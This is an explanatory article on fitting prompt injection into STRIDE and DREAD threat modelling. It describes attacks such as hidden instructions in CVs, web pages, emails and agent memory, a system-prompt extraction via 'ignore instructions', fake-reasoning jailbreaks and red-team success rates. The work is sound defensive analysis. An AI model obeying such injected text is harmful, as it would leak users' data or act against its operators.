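# Prompt injection in STRIDE and DREAD threat modelling

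## What STRIDE, DREAD and prompt injection are

STRIDE and DREAD are tools for threat modelling, the practice of examining a system's design to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. STRIDE is a list of six kinds of security threat that designers check a system against. DREAD is a score that combines five factors to rank the threats they find. Microsoft introduced STRIDE in 1999 and DREAD a few years later, when the systems under review were operating systems, databases and web sites. Prompt injection is an attack on applications that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It uses text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The term dates only from 2022, so STRIDE and DREAD were not designed with it in mind.

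### Threat modelling

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), which serves the people who write web standards, describes threat modelling as a family of structured, repeatable processes. The members of that family differ a good deal in their steps, but most of them fit under four questions. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, worked out the wording between 2006 and 2014 and explained it in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024):

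- "What are we working on?" Here the team describes the system, often with a sketch on a whiteboard.
- "What can go wrong?" This is the search for threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat needs a response, even if the response is to live with it.
- "Did we do a good job?" Shostack means both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

Shostack asks what a team is "working on" rather than "building", because "building" brings in everything the team has already built, which is hard to change, while "working on" keeps attention on what can still be changed. He avoids asking how to "fix" a threat because that excludes other reasonable answers, such as accepting the risk or redesigning the feature. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "a good enough job" in the last question. Shostack grants that this helps organisations that are just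 starting, but finds "good enough" hard to assess.

A team usually answers the first question with a data flow diagram. STRIDE helps with the second. DREAD helps with the third by ranking threats, because a team that cannot deal with them all at once has to choose an order.

A data flow diagram represents a system with a few shapes. In the notation of *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, circles stand for processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines for data stores such as files and databases, arrows for moving data, and rectangles for people and systems outside the designers' control. Threat modellers add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data passes between parts that they trust to different degrees. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) defines the boundary as a place where the two sides operate at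 different privilege levels.

The diagram of a web site's login form, for example, has a user (an outside party), a web application (a process) and a database of accounts (a data store). Four arrows connect them: the user sends a name and password, the application queries the database, the database returns a record, and the application answers the user. The trust boundary runs between the user and the application.

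Designers don't control what lies beyond the trust boundary, even if they wrote the software there. In their example of a sales-reporting system, Hernan and colleagues redraw the sales force's computers as outside parties because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's own program. Code that receives data from outside its trust boundary should therefore treat the data as malicious and validate it thoroughly, as Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) advise in *Threat Modeling*, an earlier Microsoft guide. This is routine for a login form, since a user name has a maximum length and a known set of characters.

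### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE on 1 April 1999 in *The threats to our products*, which recommended it to every Microsoft product team. The paper ran in an internal company journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Each STRIDE category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The table below pairs categories with properties as Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007) does, and takes most of its everyday examples from the chart and the original paper.

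| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else | A web page copies the system's log-on screen and collects the passwords that people type |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a message as it crosses the office network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A user denies sending an email that carries no signature |
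| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to see it | A user opens a file that is off limits to her |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system slow or unusable | An attacker crashes a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A user with a limited account becomes an administrator |

Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential event, malicious or otherwise, with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack is the action that exploits the flaw. Of the three, STRIDE classifies threats. Meier and colleagues describe it slightly differently, as covering the attacker's goals, while catalogues of attack patterns cover techniques. Prompt injection is a technique, and one technique can serve several goals, so there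 is no reason to expect it to fit neatly into one of STRIDE's six categories.

The STRIDE categories overlap. An attacker who becomes an administrator can usually read, change or shut down whatever is on the machine, so elevation of privilege tends to lead to the other threats. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, deleting a computer from a list of sales systems stops a salesperson from registering sales. This could count as denial of service, but they classify it as tampering and advise readers not to worry about the terminology. David LeBlanc, who documented both STRIDE and DREAD with Michael Howard in the book *Writing Secure Code*, conceded on a Microsoft blog that neither system had much academic rigour behind it, but defended STRIDE as a way of focusing a debate about a specific problem.

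Early on, Microsoft's teams looked for threats by brainstorming. Shostack writes that this can work for experts, though even their sessions were hard to repeat and left doubts about completeness. The method that replaced it, STRIDE per element, grew out of an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, and it relies on the observation that each kind of shape in the diagram tends to suffer particular threats. The analyst goes through the diagram one shape at a time:

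- For each data flow and data store, consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. If the store holds logs, add repudiation, because an attacker who deletes a log removes the evidence.
- For each process, consider all six.
- For each outside party, consider spoofing and repudiation.

In CODE Magazine, Howard explains some of the gaps. An attacker cannot deny service to a person directly, only to a process, store or flow that the person depends on. An attacker can elevate privilege only through a process that grants or uses higher privilege.

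On the login form, the walk produces 23 threats: two for the user, six for the web application, three for the database and three for each of the four flows. Many will be trivial. Larry Osterman, in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, gets at least 18 from a tiny diagram and says many or most are not meaningful. For instance, if a program accepts calls from anybody, it hardly matters that one caller can pose as another. The analyst still has to consider each threat, and Osterman regards this as the real work of the method. Shostack does not claim that the list holds everywhere, since it reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. He expected other organisations to extend or replace it, as several authors have since proposed to do for language models.

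### DREAD

DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Accounts of its origin differ a little. LeBlanc traces it to a security drive on Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, while *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team. The arithmetic in Howard and LeBlanc's book was simple: rate the threat from 1 to 10 on each factor, add the ratings and divide by five. Other versions start the scale at 0, including the one in OpenStack's *Security/OSSA-Metrics*, a draft scheme for flaws in cloud software:

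Risk = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

The result runs from 0 (no impact) to 10 (the worst possible outcome). LeBlanc distinguishes two factors that sound alike. Exploitability is how much work it takes to launch the attack, and reproducibility, which he calls reliability, is how well the attack works once launched.

SQL injection gives a standard example. SQL is the language in which applications send commands to databases. Suppose that the login form's code builds its query by pasting whatever the user typed as a name into the text of a SQL command. An attacker can then type something that ends the name early and carries on with a command of the attacker's own. The database receives a single string, has no means of telling which part the developer wrote, and runs all of it. A wiki page from a software project, In-Portal's *[security] Threat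 Risk Modeling*, scores SQL injection on the 0 to 10 scale, with written descriptions for the main levels:

| Factor | Question | Score | What that score stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | How much harm would the attack do? | 10 | Complete destruction of the system or its data |
| Reproducibility | How reliably does it work? | 10 | A web browser is enough, without logging in |
| Exploitability | How easy is it to launch? | 10 | A web browser is enough |
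| Affected users | How many people would it hit? | 10 | All users |
| Discoverability | How easy is the flaw to find? | 5 | An attacker could find it by guessing or by watching network traffic |

The total is 45, and 45 / 5 = 9, a high risk. The scores seem to be converted from earlier ones rather than judged afresh. Meier and colleagues had scored the same threat 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 3, and In-Portal has a 10 for each 3 and a 5 for the 2. The discoverability score is also debatable, since In-Portal's scale gives 10 to a flaw that is visible in a form, and a login page is a form. Changing that score to 10 would raise the threat's overall score to 10.

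Scores from different versions of DREAD can't be compared directly. Meier and colleagues add their ratings without dividing, so SQL injection gets 14 out of 15, where 12 or more counts as high. The Wisconsin chapter also adds without dividing but rates out of 10, which would turn In-Portal's 9 into a 45. Discoverability is hard to rate because raters have to guess what strangers will notice. OpenStack sets it to 10 by convention. Microsoft's *Call to action and resources (threat modeling for drivers)* recommends much the same, on the assumption that someone will eventually exploit any flaw. That guide rates an example attack that makes a hardware device fail at 8, 10, 7, 10 and 10. The average is 9.0, the same as SQL injection in In-Portal's table, although the device attack only interrupts people's work and destroys nothing.

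This happens because averaging gives damage the same weight as every other factor. LeBlanc tested the formula on two extremes, and both scored 8.2. One was a well-known nuisance such as pop-up adverts, with damage at 1 and the other factors at 10. The other was a catastrophic flaw that is hard to find, with discoverability at 1 and the rest at 10. He called this an obvious malfunction and sketched a repair with only three levels per factor. In his version, severity starts from damage, and reproducibility and affected users together add at most two points. Exploitability and discoverability then affect only how soon the flaw should be fixed. Microsoft has since moved away from DREAD, but according to the Wisconsin chapter, various companies and government organisations still use it.

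### Prompt injection

An application that uses a language model almost always assembles the prompt from several pieces: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often a document, web page or email that the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a 2026 report on a review by the security organisation OWASP, traces prompt injection to this single stream, because developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Developers do label the pieces and train models to give priority to the operator's text, but models respect the labels only out of a learned tendency, which an attacker's wording can overcome.

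In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt by telling it to ignore its instructions and asking what was at the start of the text. In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't use the application but plants the instructions in something the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting tool that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The recruiter has used the tool normally and may not notice anything wrong.

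Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. In both cases, a developer joins trusted instructions and untrusted content into one string, and part of the content ends up working as an instruction. Parameterised queries are a good remedy for SQL injection. The developer sends the database the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, but according to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on web sites, thanks to better defaults and better approaches such as parameterised queries.

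Nobody has a full equivalent of this remedy for language models. It works in a database because the database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model uses everything in its prompt the same way, to predict the next token. Validating input at the trust boundary doesn't help much either, because a CV has no fixed format to check it against and an attacker can keep rewording a request to get past a filter for suspicious phrases. David C lists the main defences (detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions, marking which text is data) and regards all of them as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make. They can make attacks less likely to succeed, but he thinks it "very possible" that none will ever stop injection completely, which is a judgement about current models rather than a proof.

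He would prefer designers to drop the SQL comparison and think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends limiting the damage that confusion can cause.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection uses an attacker's text to work against the instructions of an operator or user, and what the text asks for may be harmless in itself. A request to forward emails, for example, is ordinary when it comes from the mailbox's owner but an attack when it comes from a stranger's message. The two can overlap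 in direct injection, where one person may try to get past both the operator's instructions and the model's training in the same message, and some tricks work for both. A model that refused every harmful request would still be open to injection, because it would carry out harmless-looking requests for the wrong person.

### Agents

The recruiting tool can only write a score, so the worst result is an undeserved interview. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or changing records. The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on those tools, and David C measures it by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. An agent also works in steps, and each tool call adds its result to the tokens from which the agent chooses the next step, so a single task can expose it to text from many strangers.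 Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of the top risks for agents.

Some combinations of abilities are more dangerous than others, and two rules for judging them don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The researcher Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One injected instruction can make such an agent fetch the data and send it out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent that works without human approval to have any two of these abilities, and requires human oversight for an agent that has all three.

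David C recommends a simpler principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, while reading email from the public, an agent would have no access to tools that its owner would not give a member of the public.

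## Which STRIDE category prompt injection belongs to

Published threat models disagree about which STRIDE category prompt injection belongs to, and a single model can spread it and related attacks across several categories. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. It puts prompt injection under tampering, along with tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. It puts the confused deputy under elevation of privilege. It classifies a malicious tool that masquerades as a legitimate one as spoofing in one entry, but as tampering in another, where the tool uses a lookalike name.

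Prompt injection could reasonably be classified as tampering, elevation of privilege or spoofing. Another view is that it belongs to none of the six STRIDE categories.

### Four test cases

Any answer should cope with cases that differ in who the attacker is, what the attacker gets and which trust boundary the attack crosses.

- A web page makes a summary praise a product. A user asks an assistant to summarise a review page, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction to recommend the product. The text crosses the boundary between the public internet and the application when the assistant fetches the page.
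- An email makes an agent forward files. The agent reads a stranger's message while sorting its owner's inbox, then sends the owner's files to the stranger. The attack crosses the boundary with the outside world twice, once when the email comes in and again when the files go out.
- A user jailbreaks a chatbot that has no tools. The message crosses the boundary between user and application, as every message does. The answer goes back to the same user, and nothing else in the system changes.
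- An instruction waits in an agent's memory. The agent reads a web page, saves a note containing the attacker's instruction and acts on it in a later session. The text crosses the boundary with the internet on the first reading. When the agent rereads its note, the text crosses a boundary only if the designers drew one around the memory.

Designers can easily miss that second reading, because analysts usually trust data that passes between parts inside the same boundary. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool that audits the source code of agents running on people's own computers. They put a boundary in front of both the component that builds the prompt and the component that writes to memory. Text must be judged safe to place among trusted instructions before it crosses that boundary, so a suspicious note should never reach the memory.

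A jailbreak counts as prompt injection only if the user is also working against the operator's instructions, but many threat models do not distinguish between the two attacks.

### Tampering

The argument for classing prompt injection as tampering is that tampering means changing data without permission, and an injection changes the prompt, which is the data the model works from. Zhang and colleagues reach this label by asking, for each trust boundary, what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. They class untrusted text that enters the prompt or the memory as tampering. They put untrusted data that steers the agent's tools in a separate tampering category, because the two flaws look different in code and a rule written to find one would miss the other.

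The premise about changing data is weaker than it seems. In a typical case of tampering, someone alters a message as it crosses a network. But the stranger's email reaches the agent exactly as the stranger wrote it, and the application adds it to the prompt, as its developers intended.

Tampering can be defined broadly enough to include prompt injection, but the definition would then cover almost any malicious input, and the label would barely distinguish prompt injection from other attacks. Larry Osterman, in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, counts it as tampering when an attacker writes specially crafted data into a file to exploit a vulnerability. Hernan and colleagues define integrity, the property that tampering violates, as data and resources changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and a hidden instruction is hardly an appropriate addition to a prompt.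 Huang and colleagues use the category this broadly, putting SQL injection, command injection and even remote code execution (running the attacker's program on the victim's machine) under tampering.

Tampering fits the memory case best because the attack leaves a lasting change in a data store. It also fits the product summary if the analyst looks at the output, since the user gets a different summary than an accurate reading of the page would produce. For the forwarded files, it describes how the attack starts but not the harm, which is that a stranger now has the files. It doesn't fit the jailbreak, because the user types their own words into an input box meant for them.

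Tampering may be popular partly because of STRIDE per element. Under Osterman's rules in Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, data flows and data stores can suffer tampering but not spoofing or elevation of privilege. Tampering is therefore the obvious choice among the remaining categories for an analyst who notices injection in either.

### A healthcare example

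Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, provide a partial check on that explanation. They base their system on openCHA, an open-source health assistant that patients and doctors can ask questions. Their diagram has five outside parties, 33 data flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight trust boundaries. They criticise an earlier threat model, Tete's *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (2024), for listing threats without linking them to specific components.

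Nagaraja and Bahsi represented the language model as a process on the diagram because it actively handles requests. They point out that treating it as a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege.

They publish their analysis of one element of each kind, and they list prompt injection as tampering for two of them. They list direct injection for the data flow from the user to the web application, and both direct and indirect injection for the language model itself. The per-element rules can explain the label on the data flow but not the one on the model, because the model is a process and all six categories were available for processes.

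The tampering label does suit their main example of indirect injection, in which an attacker manipulates what an external medical knowledge base returns and the model then gives inaccurate recommendations. As with the product summary, the attack corrupts the content of an answer.

Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering, but malicious prompts also appear under other categories. Under information disclosure, attackers use injection to extract confidential data. Under repudiation, they alter logs to hide the injection. The spoofing entry describes an attacker who impersonates the component that normally sends prompts to the model and sends harmful ones instead. The elevation of privilege entry covers weak access controls and poorly secured keys, but not injection.

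### Elevation of privilege

By sending the email, the stranger gets the owner's files, which they could not obtain before. Elevation of privilege means gaining capabilities without permission, so the attack seems to fit that category, as long as abilities that an attacker exercises through somebody else's agent count as the attacker's own.

Osterman's example of elevation in the same Microsoft post, a buffer overflow, supports that assumption. In a buffer overflow, overlong input overwrites other parts of a program's memory and can make the program run the attacker's code. If the program is exposed to the internet, an anonymous outsider gains the privileges of the account it runs under. The program's privileges haven't changed, but the attacker is now using them. This is close to David C's description of the language model as a confused deputy.

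The memory case fits elevation of privilege nearly as well as the forwarded files do, because the attacker gains influence over sessions they took no part in. The product summary doesn't fit, because the page's owner gains some influence over the wording of a few sentences, which is not something a system grants or refuses permission to do. If any unwanted influence counted as a privilege, every successful attack would be an elevation of privilege, and the category would no longer distinguish between threats.

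Whether a jailbreak counts as elevation of privilege is more contentious. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) renames the category "Alignment Bypass" and includes both jailbreaks and indirect injection. Hernan and colleagues' definition of authorisation counts against including jailbreaks, because it concerns explicit decisions to allow or deny users access to resources. Jailbreaking a chatbot with no tools or private data gives the user no further resources, only text that the developer trained the model not to write. An operator that charges extra for certain kinds of answer could fairly call this elevation, but the label fits an ordinary chatbot poorly.

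### Spoofing

Spoofing means posing as someone or something else. Prompt injection arguably fits this category because injected text succeeds when the model mistakes it for the words of someone with authority. The fake log-on page that Kohnfelder and Garg called the "classic spoof" deceives a person rather than a model.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Applications wrap each piece of a prompt in a tag that records its role, such as user request or tool output. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only how the tag affected that activity.

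They then gave four models text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output, as happens in indirect injection. The classifier's average probability that this was user text ranged from 76% to 88%, depending on the model. Its probability for tool output never exceeded 20%, so the style of the text affected the models more than the tag did.

Another experiment linked this confusion to successful attacks. An agent had to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. Across 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it, for example by stating that the command came from the user. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the model's activity resembled its response to genuine user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the weakest resemblance and 70% in the group with the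 strongest. Impersonation therefore seems to be a large part of how injection works, at least in the models they probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Spoofing violates authentication, which means establishing identity. In these experiments, the application had correctly identified the text as coming from a web page and tagged it accordingly. The failure happened afterwards, inside the model. "Spoofing" therefore describes the deception accurately but directs attention to a check that had already succeeded.

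If we set that objection aside, spoofing covers the product summary and the forwarded files. It also covers the memory case, perhaps best of all, because the attacker's instruction comes back among the agent's own notes, possibly with no record of its source.

Spoofing covers jailbreaks in which a user imitates the operator's instructions or the model's own reasoning, but not those in which a user persuades a chatbot with a hypothetical story. Ye and colleagues count only the first kind as prompt injection. They tested this kind by attaching fake reasoning to harmful requests. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. But when they reworded the fake reasoning to remove the model's style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

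### None of them

STRIDE classifies threats by the security property they violate, but prompt injection is a technique. If it can be used to violate any of the six properties, it doesn't belong to a single category.

Hernan and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for older attacks. They describe an attack pattern as the way "one or more threats" appear in a specific technology. Their example is also the buffer overflow, which poses a threat of elevation of privilege when it lets an attacker run code. But an attacker could use the same flaw to tamper with paycheck data.

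Analysts can record the relationship in a threat tree. Hernan and colleagues recommend the trees in Michael Howard and Steve Lipner's book *The Security Development Lifecycle*, which have a STRIDE threat against one kind of element at the root and attacks that would bring it about at the leaves. Prompt injection would be a leaf on several of these trees. An analyst who cares mainly about injection could turn the drawing round, with injection at the top and the resulting threats below it. Either way, the STRIDE label goes on what the attacker achieves:

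| Case | What the attacker achieves | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Product summary | The user reads a biased summary | Tampering |
| Forwarded files | A stranger obtains private files by using the owner's agent | Information disclosure and elevation of privilege |
| Jailbroken chatbot | The user gets text that the developer wanted the model to withhold | Possibly none |
| Instruction in memory | The agent's memory now contains the attacker's instruction, which takes effect later | Tampering, then whatever the instruction causes |

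The jailbreak may not match any STRIDE threat because it can leave all six security properties intact. If the forbidden text contains no secrets, nobody has seen private data, changed a record, interrupted the service or reached a new resource. The operator may still object strongly, but for safety or reputational reasons that STRIDE wasn't built to cover.

This answer handles the four cases better than the other three answers do, because it doesn't have to fit outcomes as different as a biased summary and a stolen file into one category. The practical drawback is that STRIDE is supposed to remind people of threats, and a team working through the six letters may agree that someone could tamper with a summary but not think of a hidden instruction. Hernan and colleagues accept that analysts have to know the attacks that affect their technology. A team that files injection under no category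 therefore needs a separate list of attacks that includes it. A survey, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), compromises by giving each risk one or more letters.

### What a wrong label costs

The choice of category may not matter. David LeBlanc, who conceded on his Microsoft blog that STRIDE lacks rigour, observed that elevation of privilege can bring the other five threats with it, "all in one bundle". If so, an analyst who labels the email attack as tampering and another who labels it as elevation of privilege may be describing different stages of it. LeBlanc still valued STRIDE for focusing debate, and defended it by saying that many useful things would fail a strict academic standard.

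Huang and colleagues' list gives him some support. It puts two very similar kinds of disguised tool in different categories, but a developer who reads it will still learn about both.

The defence holds as long as the team really does debate what to do. It is weaker if the team reads the answer off the label, and Microsoft's own teaching encouraged that. Osterman wrote that each category has its own set of potential mitigations, so that after categorising the threats "you should know how to mitigate them". He listed the usual ones in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE Mitigations*, and course slides from the University of Minnesota add a few more, such as sandboxes, which confine a program to a limited environment. The email that makes an agent forward files shows how much depends on the choice:

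| Label | Usual controls | Effect on the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Digital signatures, access lists, input validation | Nobody altered the email, so a signature would be valid; a filter would catch some wordings |
| Spoofing | Authentication | Confirms who sent the email, but the stranger may be using their real name |
| Information disclosure | Encryption, access lists | The agent has permission to read the files, so neither control stops it |
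| Elevation of privilege | Permission checks, sandboxes, input validation | Can keep the files from leaving, depending on what the check asks |

Treating prompt injection as elevation of privilege leads to the most useful controls, but a team can still get them wrong. An ordinary permission check lets an attack that forwards files through, because forwarding files is part of the agent's job. The check has to consider whose text the agent has been reading, following the principle that a model's privileges should drop to that party's level. Osterman thought input validation was by far the most effective protection against elevation of privilege, but it does little for free text such as an email.

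David C recommends safeguards outside the model to limit the damage. A simple way to apply this, whichever STRIDE category is chosen, is to assume the model has already obeyed the hidden instruction and look for what would still prevent the harm. In the email attack, signatures, sender authentication and encryption would not prevent it.

Labelling prompt injection only as tampering can leave gaps in the controls, as Nagaraja and Bahsi's proposals show. They suggest input filters between the user and the web application, and fine-tuning (further training) to make the model better at rejecting improper prompts, although their own design uses the model without fine-tuning. Neither control limits what the model can do after an injection succeeds, and a filter in that position would also miss instructions from the external knowledge base. They usefully point out that security staff handle filtering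 while data scientists handle fine-tuning, and that these teams often work separately. An injection threat that appears at only one place on the diagram may therefore reach only one of them.

However, a better label doesn't guarantee better controls. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put indirect injection under elevation of privilege, but to protect a test chatbot, they stripped markup from retrieved documents and marked off the retrieved text in the prompt. These measures are meant to keep the model from following injected instructions, but they don't restrict its privileges.

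## Three ways of extending STRIDE to cover injection

A team that relies only on STRIDE's six letters may not think of prompt injection. One solution is to add a seventh letter for attacks on agents. Another is to keep the six categories but redefine them for AI. A third is to leave STRIDE unchanged and use a separate list for the language model. All three draw the analyst's attention to injection, but they affect the rest of STRIDE differently. None of their authors has published a test of whether people find more threats with the extension than without it.

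### A seventh letter: ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds the letter A to STRIDE, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". The new category covers four main kinds of attack: prompt injection, context poisoning (planting hostile material in the agent's memory or working text), unsafe tool invocation, and reasoning subversion (interfering with the steps the agent takes to reach a decision).

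ASTRIDE is also software that produces a threat model from a picture:

1. The user submits an image of a data flow diagram or other architecture drawing.
2. Software agents write a prompt for each of three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.
3. Each model works separately and returns a list of threats, with the affected component, a severity level and a suggested mitigation.
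4. The agents put the three lists into one prompt for gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which reconciles them and writes the final threat model.

Bandara and colleagues use several models so that any one model's biases matter less. They fine-tuned and tested the models with about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams, each labelled with its components, threats and mitigations. They used about 800 diagrams for training, 200 for validation during training, and 200 for testing afterwards.

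The paper gives no scores on the test diagrams, though they could have been used to measure recall (the share of labelled threats the models found) and precision (the share of reported threats that were correct). Such scores are not hard to produce. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports accuracy, precision and recall for five language models that sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72%, although those models are now old.

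Bandara and colleagues instead present sample outputs and loss curves, which show how far a model's output is from the expected answer. One model's loss was consistently higher on the validation diagrams than on the training diagrams, at times three times as high. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, which means a model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

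The sample outputs list more threats after fine-tuning. Llama-Vision already flagged prompt injection before fine-tuning, but no other threat, and afterwards it also flagged context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation. Pixtral-Vision flagged only reasoning subversion at first, then added prompt injection and context poisoning. Some of these additions could be wrong, so the longer lists aren't necessarily better. The evaluation of gpt-oss also consists of an example, with no score for the final threat models. This evidence shows that the software runs, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

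A team can add A to its own STRIDE checklist without using the software. The main objection is that A covers causes while the other six letters cover effects, so one attack gets several entries. An email that makes an agent forward files would appear twice under A, as prompt injection and as unsafe tool invocation, and once under information disclosure, as the loss of the files. A note planted in an agent's memory is both context poisoning and tampering with a data store. The prompt for gpt-oss gives "Spoofing, Prompt Injection" as examples of categories, but it has no rule for a threat that fits both.

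Double counting distorts any total or ranking, but a team can merge duplicates more easily than it can notice an omission. Having A as the only entry would be worse. An analyst who writes "A: prompt injection" beside the agent may move on without asking what the attacker would gain, and the choice of controls depends on that. Bandara and colleagues also don't specify which data flow diagram elements A applies to, so a team that uses STRIDE per element has to decide for itself.

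### New meanings for the six letters: STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep STRIDE's six categories but change what they mean. Their reason is that AI systems fail differently from ordinary software. Tampering, for example, has to cover the contamination of training data as well as changes to code. Their full table is as follows, with the examples shortened:

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example |
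|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to GPT-4 but records the private code that users submit |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants triggers in the training data that make the model misclassify things |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data |
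| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs maximise the model's energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak makes the model write content that its safety training forbids |

To use the table, an analyst maps the data flows, marks the "probabilistic trust boundaries" (a term the paper doesn't define), and looks for all six threats at each boundary. The analyst then draws attack trees and uses a risk score to choose mitigations.

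Most of the new categories are narrower than the old ones. Model inversion means recovering data that the model memorised in training, so it doesn't cover an agent that forwards files from its owner's mailbox. None of the new categories covers a stolen password or an altered database record, so a team would have to keep the original STRIDE for the rest of the system and use the same six letters with two meanings.

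Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also divide an AI system into five layers, which help more with injection than the table does. They list direct injection at the user interface and indirect injection at the application layer, where it can arrive through plugins. This gives the analyst two places to look, which is better than recording injection at a single point.

An older framework, presented in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), is also called STRIDE-AI. It starts from the assets produced over the life of a machine-learning system and uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways each part could fail and what would follow. It predates ChatGPT and addresses how people build and run machine-learning models in general. The 2026 paper does not cite it. Bandara and colleagues credit STRIDE-AI to "Zhou et al." in their text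 but to Mauri and Damiani in their bibliography.

### The STRIDE-AI chatbot test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta. The chatbot ran in a sandbox, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. In their analysis, they identified the emails as a route for indirect injection. They then wrote 50 adversarial prompts, ten in each of five groups, and ran each prompt three times because a model's answers vary. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses and settled disagreements by consensus.

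The authors then added their two defences, the markup filter and the tags around retrieved text. The table gives their success rates before and after, and the number of successes that each rate implies:

| Attack | Before | After | Implied successes before | Implied successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Payload splitting (instructions spread across an email) | 90% | 20% | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
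| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% | 24 of 30 | 4.5 of 30 |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% | 25.5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 10% | 22.5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Overall | 80% | 15% | 120 of 150 | 22.5 of 150 |

An attack can't succeed 25.5 times. The rates may be rounded to the nearest five percentage points, which would make both 25 and 26 successes 85%, but the paper doesn't mention rounding. The fall from 80% to 15% is too large for rounding to explain.

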